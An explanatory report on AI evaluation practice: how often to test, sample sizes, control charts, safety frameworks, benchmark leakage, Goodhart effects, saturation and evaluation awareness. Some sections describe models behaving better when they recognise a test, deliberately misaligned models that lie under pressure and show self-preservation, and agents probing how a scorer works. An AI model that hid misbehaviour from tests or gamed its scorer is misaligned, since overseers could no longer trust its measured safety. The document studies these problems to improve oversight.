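The same tests show why better methods matter. AISI caps each task in its narrower cyber suite at 2.5 million tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) so results stay comparable over time. With this cap, GPT-5.5 had a 100% success rate on five of the six tasks that take experts more than eight hours. When AISI removed the cap, the same model also solved the sixth on every attempt. A developer that tracks a trend under a fixed cap should therefore also run some tests without the cap.

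Event triggers work only for events that somebody notices. A supplier may update a model without announcing it, and users may gradually start asking about a drug that was rare when the operator wrote the test. Calendar tests catch such changes, but only after a delay. A sensible schedule uses both, running most tests in response to events and setting a maximum time between tests.

The operator can also create its own triggers from measurements that don't need a pharmacist, such as the refusal rate. With about 200 independent answers from before a change and another 200 from after it, the operator can detect a rise in refusals from 10% to 20% about 80% of the time. A sudden change in refusals or answer length is weak evidence about safety, but it suggests that the assistant has changed and that the full test is due.

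### How quickly capabilities change

Developers who test for dangerous capabilities need an estimate of how fast those capabilities grow. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that the length of task AI models can reliably complete has doubled roughly every four months, compared with every seven months previously. AISI estimated a similar doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's data on software tasks, or 4 months with Mythos Preview included. For its own cyber tasks, AISI estimated a doubling time of 8 months in November 2025 and 4.7 months in February 2026.

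If *d* is the doubling time and *t* the interval between tests, the growth between two tests is 2^(*t*/*d*).

| Interval | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 4.7 months | Doubling every 8 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2-fold | 1.2-fold | 1.1-fold |
| 3 months | 1.7-fold | 1.6-fold | 1.3-fold |
| 6 months | 2.8-fold | 2.4-fold | 1.7-fold |
| 12 months | 8-fold | 5.9-fold | 2.8-fold |

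A developer can use the table to calculate a deadline. Suppose it has promised stronger safeguards once its models can complete eight-hour attacks, and its latest model manages five hours. At a doubling time of four months, the next models would reach eight hours in 4 × log₂(8/5), or about 2.7 months, so a quarterly test would come slightly too late. With AISI's older estimate of an eight-month doubling time, the developer would have 5.4 months.

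This calculation is rough. Capability jumps when a new model arrives, and both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were well above AISI's earlier trend. AISI also bases the longest estimates on only six tasks, and most of its task lengths come from experts' estimates instead of timed attempts. The trend is good enough to rule out testing for dangerous capabilities only once a year at a leading developer, but not to choose between testing every ten weeks and every twelve weeks.

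It also doesn't apply to every metric. An assistant whose weights, tools and instructions stay fixed does not become more capable because another company has released a better model. The medication operator should care more about its supplier's updates and its users' questions. The operator's safeguard tests are an exception, because attackers can use the newest models to look for ways around an old system's protections.

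### How large each measurement has to be

Measuring often is of little use if each measurement is too small to show a change. Suppose the operator wants to notice if the true unsafe rate doubles from 2% to 4%. *Power* is the chance that a test detects a real change of a given size. For two independent samples, a test at the 5% level and 80% power, the number of answers in each sample is approximately

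*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)) / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

With *p*₁ = 0.02 and *p*₂ = 0.04, this gives 7.84 × 0.058 / 0.0004, or about 1,140 independent answers per measurement. With ten wordings per situation and a design effect of 5.5, each measurement needs about 6,300 answers, or 630 situations instead of the present 100. With two wordings per situation, it would need about 1,700 answers.

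These figures assume perfect labels. The automated judge has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.97, so it would flag about 4.5% of answers before the change and 6.1% after it. This gap is smaller than the true one, and false flags add noise, so the operator would need about 3,300 independent answers, or more than 18,000 in the clustered design.

The present test, even with perfect labels, has only about 20% power to detect the doubling. Running it every month would not make up for that. If a change happens at a random moment and each test detects it independently with probability π, the average delay before detection is

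delay = *T* × (1/π − 1/2)

where *T* is the interval between tests. The operator waits half an interval for the first test after the change, and then further whole intervals for as long as the tests keep missing it.

| Schedule | Power | Average delay | Chance of a false alarm in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 clustered answers every month | 20% | 4.5 months | 46% |
| 3,000 clustered answers every quarter | 49% | 4.6 months | 19% |
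| 1,140 independent answers every month | 80% | 0.75 months | 46% |
| 1,140 independent answers every quarter | 80% | 2.25 months | 19% |

The first two schedules use the same number of answers a year and detect the change about equally fast, but the quarterly one raises far fewer false alarms. The last row does better than either, with far fewer answers, because its answers are independent. An operator with a fixed budget should usually make each measurement large enough before making it more frequent.

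Evaluators can also express the delay as harm. At a million questions a year, a rise in the rate of unsafe answers from 2% to 4% adds about 1,670 unsafe answers a month. A delay of 2.25 months therefore adds about 3,750, and a delay of 0.75 months adds about 1,250. If one unsafe answer in 1,000 injures somebody, quarterly testing leads to two or three more injuries than monthly testing each time such a change occurs. The head of clinical safety can weigh those injuries against the cost of eight more tests a year.

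### False alarms and control charts

Repeated tests raise the chance of a false alarm, just as comparisons between many assistants do. With twelve independent monthly tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. With weekly tests, it is 93% over a year. Half of these alarms would be apparent improvements, but an operator who reacts only when results appear to worsen still has a 26% chance of at least one false alarm in a year of monthly tests. Engineers who have spent a few weeks looking for the cause of a random fluctuation may well ignore the next alarm, which could be real.

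Factories have had this problem for a century, and they usually handle it with a *control chart*. An analyst plots results in time order and draws a centre line at the average from when the process was stable, with limits three standard deviations above and below it. The analyst treats results within the limits as ordinary variation and starts an investigation when one falls outside them.

Suppose the stable unsafe rate is 2% and pharmacists label 1,140 independent answers a month. The standard deviation of the monthly rate is √(0.02 × 0.98 / 1,140), or 0.41 percentage points, so the limits are about 0.8% and 3.2%. An alarm for a rise would then require 37 or more unsafe answers in a month. The chance of at least one false alarm in a year is below 5%. If the true rate doubled to 4%, there would still be about a 92% chance of an alarm in the first month.

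That is more power than the 80% calculated above, despite the wider limits, because the chart compares each month with a well-established baseline instead of one other sample of the same size. Factories often set the baseline from 20 or more earlier results, but few AI systems stay unchanged for 20 months. The operator can run one large baseline test instead. If this test is ten times the size of the monthly sample, its uncertainty adds only about 5% to the standard deviation of the comparison.

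The limits also depend on whether the questions change. An operator who puts the same 1,000 questions to the assistant every month can set the limits from the spread of repeated runs. The spread of 0.4 percentage points in the constructed repeat study would put the limits 1.2 points either side of the centre line. A rise of 2 points in the true unsafe rate would raise the judge's flagged rate by about 1.5 points, and the chart would detect it in the first month about 80% of the time. However, the repeat study was short, so it probably understates the variation over several months.

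Small, lasting changes are harder to see. If the rate rises only from 2% to 3%, the chart with 1,140 answers has about a one-in-three chance of an alarm each month. A *cumulative sum chart*, or CUSUM, is better at this because it adds up small excesses:

*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + *x*ₜ − *k*)

Here *x*ₜ is the number of unsafe answers in month *t*, and *k* is halfway between the counts expected at the old rate and at the rate the operator wants to detect. For rates of 2% and 3%, *k* is 28.5. Suppose four months bring 31, 33, 30 and 34 unsafe answers. None reaches 37, so the ordinary chart raises no alarm, but the sum rises to 2.5, 7, 8.5 and then 14. If the operator had set the alarm at 10, it would go off in the fourth month.

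A control chart is designed for a process that is meant to stay the same. After a planned model change, the operator should compare the old and new versions directly and then start a new chart. If the supplier updates the model every month, no chart will have a usable baseline, and the operator has to rely on a large enough test before each update.

### What safety frameworks and laws require

Developers have often used the amount of training to decide when to evaluate a model. In its first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to evaluate models at every sixfold increase in *effective compute* (training computation adjusted for better algorithms) and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. Anthropic's October 2024 policy called for a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning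 and elicitation. Both companies have since revised these documents. Combining the two triggers was sensible because compute captures growth during training, while the time limit covers better ways of using a model after its training has finished.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice also combines events and dates. Developers that sign its Safety and Security Chapter commit to lighter evaluations at trigger points they define themselves, for example by time, compute, stage of development or user access. They also commit to updating their report on a model when they have reason to think their case for its safety no longer holds. The chapter's examples include further training, new tools, changed uses, serious incidents and better evaluation methods. For their most capable models, signatories update the report at least every six months, with exceptions such as when the model hasn't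 changed. They review their safety framework at least once a year.

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires developers of frontier models to publish a report before or when they release a new or substantially modified model. Large developers must review their safety frameworks every year. They must also send summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use to the state, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. Illinois will require annual audits from 2028.

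These intervals apply to different activities. An annual audit may be enough to check whether a company followed its procedures, since those change slowly. It can't be the only measurement of capability if task lengths grow eightfold between audits. Even over the Code's six months, task lengths would grow nearly threefold, so most of the Code's protection against fast changes has to come from the triggers. Developers define many of those themselves, so an outside reader should ask for the list of triggers as well as the latest result.

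### What practitioners report about monitoring

There is still no agreed interval for evaluating AI systems in use. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller et al., 2026) summarises three NIST workshops, held in April and May 2025 with more than 200 participants, and a review of 87 papers. It lists the right cadence among the open questions. Participants asked what should determine the cadence, whether events or time should trigger a new evaluation, and whether "continuous" really means continuous. The literature also left open when a developer may stop evaluating an old model. Withdrawal seems a natural point to stop, but a developer can't withdraw a model whose weights the public has already downloaded.

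Several of the problems that Rao and colleagues collected affect any schedule:

- Participants wanted performance baselines, and thresholds for deviations that would trigger a review or a correction. Without them, a monthly figure has nothing to cross.
- Correct labels for real conversations often arrive late, cost a lot or don't exist. An operator can then collect answers every minute and still be unable to calculate an unsafe rate.
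- Vendors add features faster than some organisations can check them, and human reviewers struggle to keep up as the number of users grows.
- Field studies can wait months for internal approval, by which time the system may have changed.
- Outside evaluations are often single events, with no arrangement for repeating them.

Rao and colleagues grouped statements from participants and papers into themes. They did not count how many organisations face each problem or test whether one schedule catches failures sooner than another. Their material also dates from the first half of 2025, so some of the gaps may have narrowed. The study is good evidence that practitioners had no standard to follow, but operators can't use it to choose an interval.

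### A schedule for the medication assistant

The operator can use the calculations above and the number of answers its pharmacists can label to decide how often to measure. Labeling 50 answers a day at two minutes each takes a pharmacist 100 minutes. At that rate, labeling 1,140 answers takes 23 days, so a month is about the shortest interval over which the operator could expect to notice a doubling in live use.

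| What the operator measures | Collection | Analysis | Reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals and length of answers | Every live answer | Daily, on a control chart | To engineers, when a limit is crossed |
| Unsafe rate in live use | 50 randomly chosen answers a day, labelled by pharmacists | Monthly, on a control chart | To the head of clinical safety, monthly |
| Unsafe rate on the test questions | Before any change of model, tools or system prompt, and at least quarterly | After each full run | To the head of clinical safety, before the change goes live |
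| The judge's error rates | With each new assistant or judge, and at least quarterly | Before anyone uses the judge's results | With the unsafe rate |
| Definition, scope and mix of questions | With each new user group or serious incident, and at least yearly | At the same review | To everyone who uses the metric |
| Reported injuries | Continually | The same day | To the head of clinical safety, the same day |

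The monthly sample includes one randomly chosen answer per conversation, since several answers to the same user would not be independent. If the chart shows an alarm, the operator should take a second, larger sample within days. The operator should decide before any alarm occurs whether to restrict the assistant until the second result is in. If the alarm concerns missed emergencies, restricting the assistant at once is the safer choice, because a false alarm would only reduce service for a few days.

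## How benchmarks lose their value in use

The medication operator's 1,000 questions may be less informative in their tenth run than in their first, even if nobody edits them, although the schedule assumes they will be equally informative. The questions can leak into a supplier's training data, or engineers can tune the assistant in ways that raise its score without improving its advice. Every version may score at the same end of the scale, so the test no longer distinguishes between them. A model can also learn to tell a test from a real conversation.

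### Leakage into training data

Developers train language models on text from the web, so a benchmark that anyone can download may end up in the training data. Some questions were public before the benchmark was made, since 38.2% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed drew on human exams and other existing sources. In a safety test, this leakage makes a system look safer than it is. If an assistant would normally give unsafe answers to 4% of the questions but has memorised safe answers to half of them, the test will show an unsafe answer rate of about 2%.

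Developers often suspect leakage but cannot prove it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports a score of 99.79% on competition mathematics problems from 2025, but adds that leakage may have inflated the score.

In *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) measured directly how much leakage can raise a score. The experiment used 2,048 new programming tasks with four possible answers each. Each right answer depended on a private fact that nobody could work out from the task, so a model that had not seen the fact could only guess. Singh trained two versions of the same model, showed each version the facts for a different half of the tasks, and compared them on every task. Seeing the facts raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 percentage points, depending on the model and the programming language.

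Rewording the tasks hardly reduced the gain, and changing their structure still left a gain of 2.8 to 5.6 points. An operator therefore can't make a leaked test valid again by paraphrasing its questions. These effect sizes come from two models that saw each fact many times, so an operator can't use them to correct scores on other benchmarks.

Evaluators can rarely search a model's training data, so they look for signs of leakage in its behaviour. One common check is to give the model the first part of an item and see whether it completes the rest word for word. *How Much Is Left Matters* (Anand, 2026) measured how often this check is wrong, using seven models and 60 recent competition problems, half of them newer than every model. Exact completion produced no false positives when the models received 40% or 60% of a problem, but it produced them in 8.6% of cases when the models received 80%.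 Many of the problems end with a stock request such as "Find m+n", which a model can guess without having seen the problem in training.

The check can also miss leakage. Earlier research found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could exactly complete the text of 54.6% of the problems in a well-known mathematics benchmark. Anand tested a model that another developer had made by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B further, and found almost no signs of memorisation beyond those shared by models from other families. The newer model may have lost the ability to recite the problems but kept the advantage of having seen them. This explanation is only plausible, but it is a good reason to treat a clean result as weak evidence that there was no leakage.

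Other detectors compare how well a model predicts the benchmark's text under different conditions. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert, 2026) tested three of them on 25 models, and only 201 of 335 results (60%) were correct. One detector needs a comparison set that closely resembles the benchmark but is new to the model. If the two sets differ in style, the detector can report leakage that never happened. Another needs more text than most benchmarks contain. The third, CoDeC, gave high scores both to text that models had trained on and to held-back text from the same source.

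Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Tells*, report much better results with a method that needs only a model's output. The model predicts selected words in a document, first on its own and then with similar documents placed before it. The extra context usually helps with new text but interferes with memorised text. The method found 89% of the datasets that the models had trained on when it was set to wrongly flag 5% of unseen datasets.

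The two studies differ mainly because Lau and colleagues set an easier task, distinguishing training data from datasets that appeared later. CoDeC did about as well as their method on that task. An evaluator usually needs to know whether one particular benchmark leaked into a model that has certainly read similar material, so the 60% figure is the better guide to practice.

Error rates like these determine how far an evaluator can trust a detector's result. Suppose 20 of 100 benchmarks have leaked. If a detector finds 89% of leaks and raises false alarms on 5% of clean benchmarks, 82% of its alarms are correct, and only 3% of the benchmarks it clears have leaked. If a detector is right 60% of the time on both leaked and clean benchmarks, only 27% of its alarms are correct, and 14% of the benchmarks it clears have leaked, compared with 20% of all the benchmarks.

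*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) notes that every detector looks for past leakage and can't certify that a benchmark will stay clean. It recommends recording what leaked, what access the auditor had, the detector's false alarm rate, and the time between the benchmark's release and the model's training cutoff. Zarzecki and colleagues consider open records of training data more reliable than any detector they tried. An operator without such records can write new situations to the same specification as the old ones. If the assistant does clearly worse on the new ones, leakage is a likely cause.

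### Blind test sets

Evaluators can also prevent leakage by keeping the items secret. In July 2026, NIST announced a programme of this kind, the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE). Researchers can give NIST an unpublished dataset and a task to perform on it, and developers can volunteer their models. According to its road map (NIST, 2026), the agency will publish each model's scores with measures of uncertainty. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a second aim, to make it harder for developers to tune models to known benchmarks.

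AITE started with three image-analysis tasks (on quantum dots, genomics data and events in videos) and results from one model. NIST hopes to have hundreds of tests eventually. It warns in its *FAQs* that performance on the present tasks may not carry over to new ones. None of the three tasks measures whether a model behaves safely, so for now safety evaluators can copy AITE's method but can't get safety results from it.

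Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking the test. NIST protects the data as "controlled unclassified information", a US government category for sensitive material. The audit that found major faults in 42% of safety tasks was possible only because the auditors could inspect those tasks. The owner of a blind test can reduce this problem by letting independent experts read the items in confidence, publishing a sample, and releasing the whole set when it retires the test.

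A test also stays blind only while its owner controls where the questions go. The medication operator sends every question to its supplier's servers, where the supplier could store them. A contract can forbid storing them, but the operator should also replace some of its situations every year. It should limit how many versions a supplier may submit, because a supplier that sees separate scores for fifty versions can work out what the hidden test rewards.

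### Optimisation against the score

*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) traces benchmarks' loss of value in use to an observation by the economist Charles Goodhart that statistical regularities in monetary policy tended to break down once officials used them for control. Marilyn Strathern later generalised this to the familiar version of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. This can happen when developers train on public data that contains a benchmark's test items, report only favourable results, or tune a model to its raters' preferences.

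A benchmark can lose its value without anyone cheating. Suppose 20 versions of the medication assistant have the same true flagged rate of 5%, and the number of flags varies by chance with a standard deviation of 4, as in the constructed repeat study. The best of the 20 will then have about 42 flags on average instead of 50, so an operator who keeps that version will report an improvement that doesn't exist.

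Deliberate tuning can do more damage. In the earlier calculation, the judge flagged 21 of the 26 unsafe answers and 29 safe ones. Suppose it flagged all 29 safe answers because they didn't mention a doctor, and engineers respond by ending every answer with "ask your doctor". The false flags disappear, but the added sentence also leads the judge to pass 10 of the 21 unsafe answers it used to catch. The flagged rate falls from 5% to 1.1%, while the true unsafe rate stays at 2.6% because the doses are as dangerous as before.

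The usual correction makes this error worse. With the judge's old sensitivity and specificity, the formula gives a negative number, which an analyst would report as zero. The tuning has changed the judge's error rates, and the operator can find this out only by having pharmacists label a new sample. The new sample would give a sensitivity of 0.42 and a specificity of 1, and with those values the formula gives 2.6% again.

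It is harder to find measured cases where a safety score improves but behaviour does not. In *Training Natural Schemers* (2026), researchers deliberately made models misaligned, trained them further on a sales task, and ran 13 standard benchmarks at different stages. The misaligned version of Kimi K2.6 showed more self-preservation and lied more under pressure. The sales training moved most of its scores back towards normal but made it lie even more under pressure. Someone who saw only the scores that recovered would have thought the model was safer. However, the sales training did not target the benchmarks, so this case shows only that scores can improve when behaviour does not.

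Two other studies have the same limitation. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) reports that a small Llama model, after further training on mathematics problems, was less harmful than the original on one safety benchmark and more harmful on another. *IatroBench* (2026) found that most of the medical answers it tested did little harm through what they stated, but that safety benchmarks seldom count harm from withheld help. Goodhart's law could explain this if developers train models to avoid harmful statements but ignore withheld help. However, the study could not observe how the models were rewarded, and it did not find the larger gap it had predicted with more intense safety training.

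A convincing test would change the reward and measure both kinds of harm, as *IatroBench* suggests. Until someone runs one, the argument that Goodhart's law applies to safety testing rests mainly on the law's mechanism, which is strong, and on indirect evidence. The operator should still keep a second set of questions that the engineers never see and check the judge again after each round of tuning, since these precautions take little effort.

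### Running out of range

A benchmark stops separating systems when they all score near the top or bottom of its scale, which developers call *saturation*. This matters most for tests of dangerous capabilities, because many of them work by ruling danger out. A model that fails simple hacking exercises probably can't carry out a serious attack, but once a model passes them all, the exercises no longer show whether it can.

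METR has reached this point with its time horizons. In May 2026 it called estimates above 16 hours unreliable, because only 5 of its 228 tasks are that long. If a model completes three of the five, the 95% interval for its success rate runs from about 23% to 88%, which is too wide to tell whether the true rate is above or below the 50% that defines a time horizon.

Anthropic's 2026 system cards show what one developer does when its tests stop being useful. The table combines the card for Claude Opus 4.6 with Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, which followed in July.

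| Risk | What the tests could no longer do | What Anthropic used instead |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Track progress: Opus 4.6 scored about 100% on Cybench, with 30 attempts per task | By July, two new benchmarks and attacks on simulated networks run by AISI |
| AI that automates AI research | Rule the capability out: Opus 4.6 had roughly reached the preset limits | Staff judgement, including a survey of 16 employees, and a report on the risk of sabotage |
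| Help with known chemical or biological weapons | Settle with full confidence whether Opus 5 crosses the threshold | Protections that assume it does |
| Harmful requests | Leave room for improvement: older tests were close to saturation | Harder requests, from Opus 4.6 onwards |

With the new cyber tests, Anthropic could again measure some differences between its models. Opus 5 did better than Opus 4.8 but worse than Mythos 5, especially at exploiting the software flaws it found. But models eventually score near the maximum on harder tests too, and the old tests became useless to Anthropic while its models were improving fast.

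The staff survey is weaker evidence than the tests it replaced. None of the 16 employees believed that Opus 4.6 could fully automate the job of an entry-level, remote researcher at Anthropic, given current or near-future tools. Even if they were a random sample, up to 17% of staff could have disagreed. They also work for the company that wanted to release the model. Some thought the model could already do the job with sufficiently powerful supporting software. Anthropic acknowledged that such assessments are difficult and subjective. It therefore prepared the sabotage report that its policy requires once a model crosses the threshold, without waiting to be sure that Opus 4.6 had crossed it.

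A developer that assumes a model has crossed a threshold doesn't need a precise measurement. The developer may end up restricting a harmless model, but that mistake is safe. The approach works only while the developer has adequate protections for the next level. Without them, the developer again needs to know whether the model has reached that level.

Tests of unsafe behaviour become less useful when failures are too rare to count. If the rate fell to 0.1%, the medication operator would see about one unsafe answer per run. Harder questions would produce more failures, but OpenAI's older evaluation showed that they can be a poor guide to changes in ordinary use. The operator should use hard questions to find weaknesses and a larger sample of ordinary questions to estimate the rate of unsafe answers.

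### Models that recognise the test

A model may behave better when it notices that someone is testing it. Noticing the test is called *evaluation awareness*. OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, reported in September 2025 that its rate rose from 2% to 20.6% during one experimental training run.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of cases when it doesn't recognise a test and never when it does. If it recognises 2% of test cases as tests, the measured rate of misbehaviour is 4.9%. If it recognises 20.6%, the measured rate is 4.0%. The measured rate has fallen by almost a fifth, but users get the same behaviour as before. The bias would be much larger if the model mainly recognised the questions most likely to make it misbehave. For example, a scenario in which an AI system can blackmail an executive may be both the item most likely to elicit misbehaviour and the easiest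 to identify as a test.

The usual sign that a model suspects it is being tested is a remark to that effect in its reasoning. The absence of such a remark isn't reassuring, because a model can recognise a test without writing so. Models can also show interest in a test in other ways. METR reported in August 2026 that the agents behind a July attack on the company Hugging Face seemed driven mainly by interest in how the scorer worked.

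The effect of test awareness on measured safety is the difference between a model's behaviour with and without that awareness, on the same questions. Anthropic inhibited Claude Opus 4.6's internal representations of being in a test, then ran behavioural audits and tests of deception and sycophancy. If a model behaves worse after such a change, its ordinary score may have depended on recognising the test. The change could also have disturbed something else in the model, so a good study repeats the test after an unrelated disturbance of the same size. Developers should publish the results with and without the change side by side.

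*Training Natural Schemers* provides evidence from 2026 of a related danger, that a model behaves differently depending on oversight. Of the default safety benchmarks the researchers ran, only StrongREJECT, which tests whether models refuse harmful requests, detected the misaligned models, and only before the sales training. A model can therefore have a serious defect and still get normal scores on most standard tests. The researchers had built these models to be misaligned, so the result doesn't show how common such behaviour is in commercial products.

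The medication operator can't alter its supplier's model, but it can make the test harder to recognise. Invented questions are often easy to spot because they are complete and correctly spelled. The operator can show pharmacists a mixture of test questions and helpline questions and ask which are which. If the pharmacists are right nine times in ten, a model could probably tell them apart too. The operator should then use more wording from real questions, and compare the rates of unsafe answers to real and invented questions about the same situations.

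### Whether to keep using benchmarks

Some practitioners already evaluate safety without published benchmarks. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Between Rigor and Reality*, interviewed five developers of safety benchmarks between November 2025 and January 2026. Those who worked in industry said they relied on red-teaming, user logs and user feedback instead. One thought companies often publicise safety benchmarks as part of a "PR campaign". Another feared that the benchmarks give developers a false sense of safety. The sample was small and recruited partly through the researchers' own contacts, so it can't show how common these views are.

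Benchmarks can also fail to predict how a model will behave after further training. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) compared models' scores on seven safety benchmarks with the harmful behaviour the models developed in later training. Most of the benchmarks predicted little of it. Safer scores on the best predictor, a sycophancy test, went with less harmful behaviour in one training environment (a correlation of −0.87) but had no clear relationship with harmful behaviour in another.

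Without benchmarks, the public would have less information about AI systems, because companies rarely share their internal tests. One developer whom Li and colleagues interviewed valued safety benchmarks because people could use them to hold companies to account without depending on the companies' own work. Buyers also need a common test to compare products.

A benchmark that has decayed can still be useful if evaluators know the direction of the error.

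| Problem | Test of unsafe behaviour | Test of dangerous capability |
|---|---|---|
| Leakage | The model looks safer | The model looks more capable |
| Optimisation against the score | The model looks safer | The model looks more capable, if the developer wants a high score |
| Running out of range | The test can't separate systems that rarely fail | The test can't rule out danger |
| Recognition of the test | The model looks safer, if it behaves better when watched | The model looks less capable, if it holds back |

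A bad result on an old safety test is therefore still worth acting on, even when a good result is little evidence of safety. If the medication assistant gives a dangerous answer to a question that has been online for two years, it will probably do no better on new ones. It is better to use benchmarks to compare systems and catch old failures that return, and to base release decisions on them only in combination with fresh questions, attacks by human testers and evidence from use.

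### Retiring a benchmark

Li and colleagues note that the field has no established norms for retiring a benchmark. Software projects warn users when a version is out of date, but researchers go on citing benchmarks long after conditions have changed. The meaning of an item can also change. Hate speech takes on new forms, and a dose once considered safe may be considered unsafe after health authorities revise their advice.

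Before the first run, the medication operator should write its rules for when to retire the test, since it will be tempted to drop the test after a bad result and keep it after a good one.

| Sign | What the operator does |
|---|---|
| The assistant does clearly worse on fresh situations than on old ones | Stops using the old situations for release decisions |
| The flagged rate falls but the pharmacists' unsafe rate doesn't | Replaces or recalibrates the judge, and retires the metric if the gap remains |
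| Versions that pharmacists rate very differently get the same score | Adds questions or harder situations |
| Real questions draw more unsafe answers than matched test questions | Rewrites the test from real questions |
| Medical advice or users' questions have changed | Relabels the affected items and issues a new version |

The signs are reliable only with enough data. The operator needs about 760 independent answers from each set to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between an unsafe rate of 1% on old questions and 3% on fresh ones. It can collect the answers to fresh questions over several runs, but should fix their number beforehand rather than stop as soon as the difference looks large.

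The head of clinical safety, not the product team, should decide whether to retire a test. When the operator retires a test, it should run it once more alongside its replacement, publish a dated notice giving the reason, and mark earlier reports that relied on the test. The old questions can stay in use as a quick check for failures that engineers believe they have fixed. If the test was blind and its questions no longer need to be secret, the operator should publish them so that outsiders can look for faults in the questions used to assess past releases.
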